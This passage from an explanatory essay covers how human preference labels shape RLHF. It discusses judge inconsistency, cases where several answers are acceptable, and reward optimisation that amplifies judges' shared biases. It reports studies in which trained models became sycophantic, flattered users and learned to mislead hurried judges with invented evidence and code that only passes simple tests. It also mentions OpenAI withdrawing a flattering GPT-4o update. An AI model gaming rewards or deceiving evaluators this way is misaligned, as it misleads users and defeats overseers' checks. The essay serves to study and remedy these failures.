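In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 per cent of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

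The best-known result from Ghafouri and colleagues' study is that removing inconsistent judges flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts, but this figure may combine the changes from two separate comparisons. They simulated panels of five drawn from all the judges, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from all the judges, those from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11 per cent), and those from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Adding the two counts gives 18.7 per cent, close to the published figure. They also report that filtering shifts the average rating by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would shift the overall average by about half as much.

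The study's method for identifying inconsistent judges is also a problem. For this analysis, the study measured how much a judge's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that judge's ratings, rather than using repeated items. A judge who gives 90 to every request that mentions self-harm therefore counts as more consistent than one who gives 10 to a worried parent's question and 95 to a request for a method, although the second judge may be reading more carefully. This could explain why the "consistent" judges rated requests as more harmful overall. The result shows that a small panel's verdict depends on which judges the developer keeps, but not that the filter keeps the better ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

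Their advice to show each judge 5 to 8 per cent of items twice holds up better. They suggest placing the repeats at least 20 items apart, preferably in different sessions, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per judge. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent adds $250. The repeats would show whether judges disagree because their views differ or because they are guessing, which more labels without repeats can never do. Repeats would not reveal that one judge takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, since both may apply their meanings consistently.

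### More than one acceptable answer

Asking a judge to choose between two answers also hides cases in which the judge would accept both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three AI answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts, which covered subjects such as religion, language and work. For example, people from different regions may reasonably prefer different answers about the year of Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963.

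On 85 prompts (79 per cent), at least two of the three answers won a majority. Keeping only the most popular answer would discard the others. Chua and colleagues conclude that this procedure measures which answer is most acceptable, not the range of answers people accept.

The figure of 79 per cent is weaker evidence of distinct Malaysian points of view than it looks. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers. If they had accepted that share at random, an answer would win a majority 72 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent of prompts would have at least two such answers. On the stricter test of unanimous approval, the result was only slightly above chance. Two or more answers passed on 21.5 per cent of prompts, compared with about 18 per cent expected from random marking. The participants' written reasons suggest that they did read the answers, and some of the reasons reflect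 real differences in outlook. But the count mainly shows that people often accept several answers when they are allowed to.

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives two equally acceptable answers nearly equal rewards, rather than discarding the less popular one. The less popular answer is lost when the system is trained on those rewards, because a small β turns a slight difference in reward into a large difference in how often the system gives each answer. Letting judges mark "both acceptable" would at least record which differences the developer should not exaggerate.

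### What users don't notice

People may also have clear preferences that miss something important. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI replies to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a therapist. Two AI judges then rated how far each reply soothed the poster, offered another way to see the situation (reframing), or agreed with the poster's account of who was to blame and why (endorsement).

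The friend and the therapist were both more soothing than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the reverse. Chi and colleagues had 94 American adults rate 90 of the replies, with about three people per reply, to find out whether ordinary people notice the difference. They rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. In 30 cases, two clinically trained judges had both found a form of endorsement in a reply, and a majority of the lay judges spotted it in only 18 of them.

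Training on these helpfulness ratings would give a system almost no signal to avoid endorsement. The ratings don't show that users reward endorsement, because the 0.09-point difference is within the noise.

The expert standard is also questionable. The two trained judges agreed well about soothing (.80) but much less about endorsement (.40), and the 30 cases are those on which they agreed. With so few cases, the lay judges' true detection rate could be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent. Endorsement is also sometimes right, for example when someone really has been mistreated. Chi and colleagues did not track whether endorsement harmed anyone.

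Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring an outcome in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with an AI that took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the flattering replies as higher in quality.

### How optimisation magnifies a shared bias

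Training widens the gap between preference and quality. Suppose a developer collects so many labels that the judges' individual errors (E) average out completely. The reward then consists only of the part that follows the target (T) and the bias the judges share (S). The simplest way to optimise against this reward is to have the system write n answers and keep the one with the highest reward.

Before selection, the answers have no bias on average. Some are longer or more flattering than usual and others are less so. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and if T and S both follow bell curves, they contribute to that height in proportion to their variances. These are the average gains for reward models built from the mixed panel (T = .30, S = .10) and the like-minded panel (T = .30, S = .30):

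| Answers to choose from | Mixed: reward | Mixed: quality | Mixed: bias | Like-minded: reward | Like-minded: quality | Like-minded: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 1.19 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.40 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.44 | 1.83 | 0.61 | 2.98 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

The like-minded panel's system earns a higher reward but writes worse answers. Its bias also grows with the number of answers to choose from. With 100 answers, the typical answer users see is more biased than 96 per cent of those the system would write without selection, even though the judges' taste has not changed.

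Assuming bell curves probably understates the problem, because quality then keeps rising along with bias. In practice, an answer that is already fully correct can still be made more flattering. Once quality stops improving, further optimisation only increases bias, and may reduce quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using one reward model in place of human judges and fitting others to its labels. As they optimised against the fitted models, the score from the original model first rose and then fell.

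Bai and colleagues at Anthropic fitted separate reward models to two halves of their data, trained a system against one and scored its answers with the other. They report significant failures at very high rewards. This check detects errors specific to one half of the labels, but not a taste common to both.

Anthropic told the crowdworkers who labeled its data that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Two judges who never click on links can agree perfectly that the answer with a source looks better, and training on their labels rewards a system for inventing sources.

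### Flattery and false confidence

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five leading AI assistants. They also found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a judge preferred in Anthropic's published preference labels. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored such an answer higher.

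This is unsurprising given Anthropic's procedure, because the judge was usually the person the system was agreeing with. But Sharma and colleagues found that some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the labels were not the only cause. They also found that optimising against a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and not others.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could raise approval without raising quality. They used programming problems and questions about long passages, both of which have right answers, and gave the judges only a few minutes for each item. After RLHF, the judges approved more of the system's answers, but the answers were not correct more often.

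The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted also rose, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The trained system had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were hard to read. Nobody had instructed it to mislead, but persuasive mistakes earned more reward than obvious ones.

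Measuring agreement among these judges would not have exposed the problem, because if a false argument convinces most people who have five minutes to read it, they will agree that it is right. Wen and colleagues could see the failure only because they had an answer key. Judges with more time would presumably have caught more errors, so the size of the effect applies to hurried judging, which is how companies collect many of their labels.

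In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

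The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a trial before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reaction, and later called that the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether users like a system can't detect the problem of users liking it too much. The testers were judging something else, so their unease, though vague, was more informative than more favourable reactions from users would have been.

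### Remedies that researchers have tested

Separate labels for helpfulness and safety are one of the easier remedies. In *Safe RLHF*, training on one overall preference was enough to make the system notably more helpful, but separate labels let the developer adjust the balance between the two during training instead of leaving it to each judge. The comparisons between systems relied on the preferences of GPT-4 and human judges, so they may reflect a taste that both share.

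A developer can also train directly against a bias, but only once someone has noticed it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, generated examples in which a user states an opinion about a claim and the correct answer doesn't depend on that opinion. A short round of training on these examples made the models less likely to follow the user's opinion on new questions.

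When biases come from hurried judging, developers can help judges notice more. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a model that OpenAI researchers trained to point out errors in code. The model found many bugs that human reviewers missed, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone. Detecting deception inside the system is harder. Wen and colleagues tried a method that can recognise models deliberately trained to deceive, but it did not work on models that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

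Some developers replace human labels with labels from an AI model that applies written principles. Coyne notes that early studies found this about as effective as human labels, and it is much cheaper. This method shifts the choice of values to whoever writes the principles, and the labelling model may be biased, like the four AI judges that rated polite counselling above good counselling. In one variation, members of the public choose the principles, which gives them some authority without asking them to compare thousands of answers.

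When an answer can be checked, developers increasingly reward the system for writing code that passes tests or reaching a correct result, instead of using human preferences. This removes the judges' shared bias, but the system can exploit any gaps in the tests. The method helps little with advice, tone or emotional support, where developers still rely heavily on human judgment.

For those uses, the developer can learn most from the answers the system gives after training. The reward model has pushed them towards whatever the judges overrate, so errors that were rare in the original pairs may now be common. People who supplied no labels and don't come from the same vendor should grade a few hundred of these answers, with enough time to check facts and follow links. If the reward has risen but the new graders' scores haven't, the system has learned to please the original judges.
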